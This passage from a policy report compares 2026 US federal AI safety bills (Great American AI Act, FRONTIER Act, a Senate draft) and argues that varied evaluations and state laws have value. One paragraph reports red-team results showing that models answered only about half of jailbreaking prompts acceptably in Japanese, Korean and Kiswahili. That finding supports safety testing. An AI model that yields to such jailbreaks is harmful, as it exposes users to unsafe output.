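| Great American AI Act, June | Safety plans and audits every six months for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Freezes laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft |
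| FRONTIER Act, July | Safety plans for large developers; licensed outside verifiers for the very largest | Revised version would override only weaker laws | Introduced in the House; under revision |
| Senate draft, September | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; government power to block a release | Overrides state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |

Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* compares the first two drafts. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, grew out of the second. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that it would apply above 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws, and that the Commerce Department could adjust this threshold and license the verifiers.

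Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then must start again in the new Congress.

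Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz are negotiating an AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September the talks were still the most likely route to a law in 2026, but that senators disagreed on how far the law should go.

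A national law would change little for laboratories that train modest models, because they are already below the state thresholds. A mid-sized laboratory that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in revenue might file one transparency report instead of three short, nearly identical ones. It would benefit more if the law prevented a dozen other states from writing incompatible rules later. But if Congress created the power to block releases, it could face a much stricter test than any state now imposes. None of the bills would reduce its obligations in Europe.

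### Reasons to keep some differences

Different tests can catch different failures. Suppose two tests each miss a dangerous ability 30% of the time (an invented figure). If their misses have unrelated causes, both tests miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), compared with nearly 30% if the second test is a copy of the first.

In the network's language tests, at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers to only about half the jailbreaking prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, a weakness that testers working only in English could have missed. Testing in English was also useful, as Vij and colleagues found that both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

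States can also learn from each other's laws. Illinois will start annual audits in 2028, and other states can see what the audits cost and whether they find anything. If Congress had adopted the June draft's three-year freeze at the end of 2026, the freeze would probably have blocked the first two years of those audits. The draft would have required federal audits instead, but every large developer would have had the same kind of audit, so there would have been no other design to compare it with.

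A single standard may also end up weak. New York, for example, moved closer to California by dropping its stricter requirement for third-party scrutiny. But a national law would raise the requirements in every state that has none. Trahan's revised bill would do this without lowering the requirements in stricter states, so it best addresses the concern about weak standards, though companies would also have more rules to follow.

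A common evidence file, shared test suites and recognition of evaluators all let each country make its own decision about a model. Recognizing another country's results gives up part of that decision, because the foreign authority has chosen what counts as an adequate test. Countries could keep their differences without making small developers pay for every one. In the joint exercises, members checked the languages their own staff knew. Authorities could divide up harms in the same way and add all the results to one file. A developer would pay for its tests only once, and the EU might then restrict its model because of evidence about manipulation, while California, whose law does not cover manipulation, took no action.
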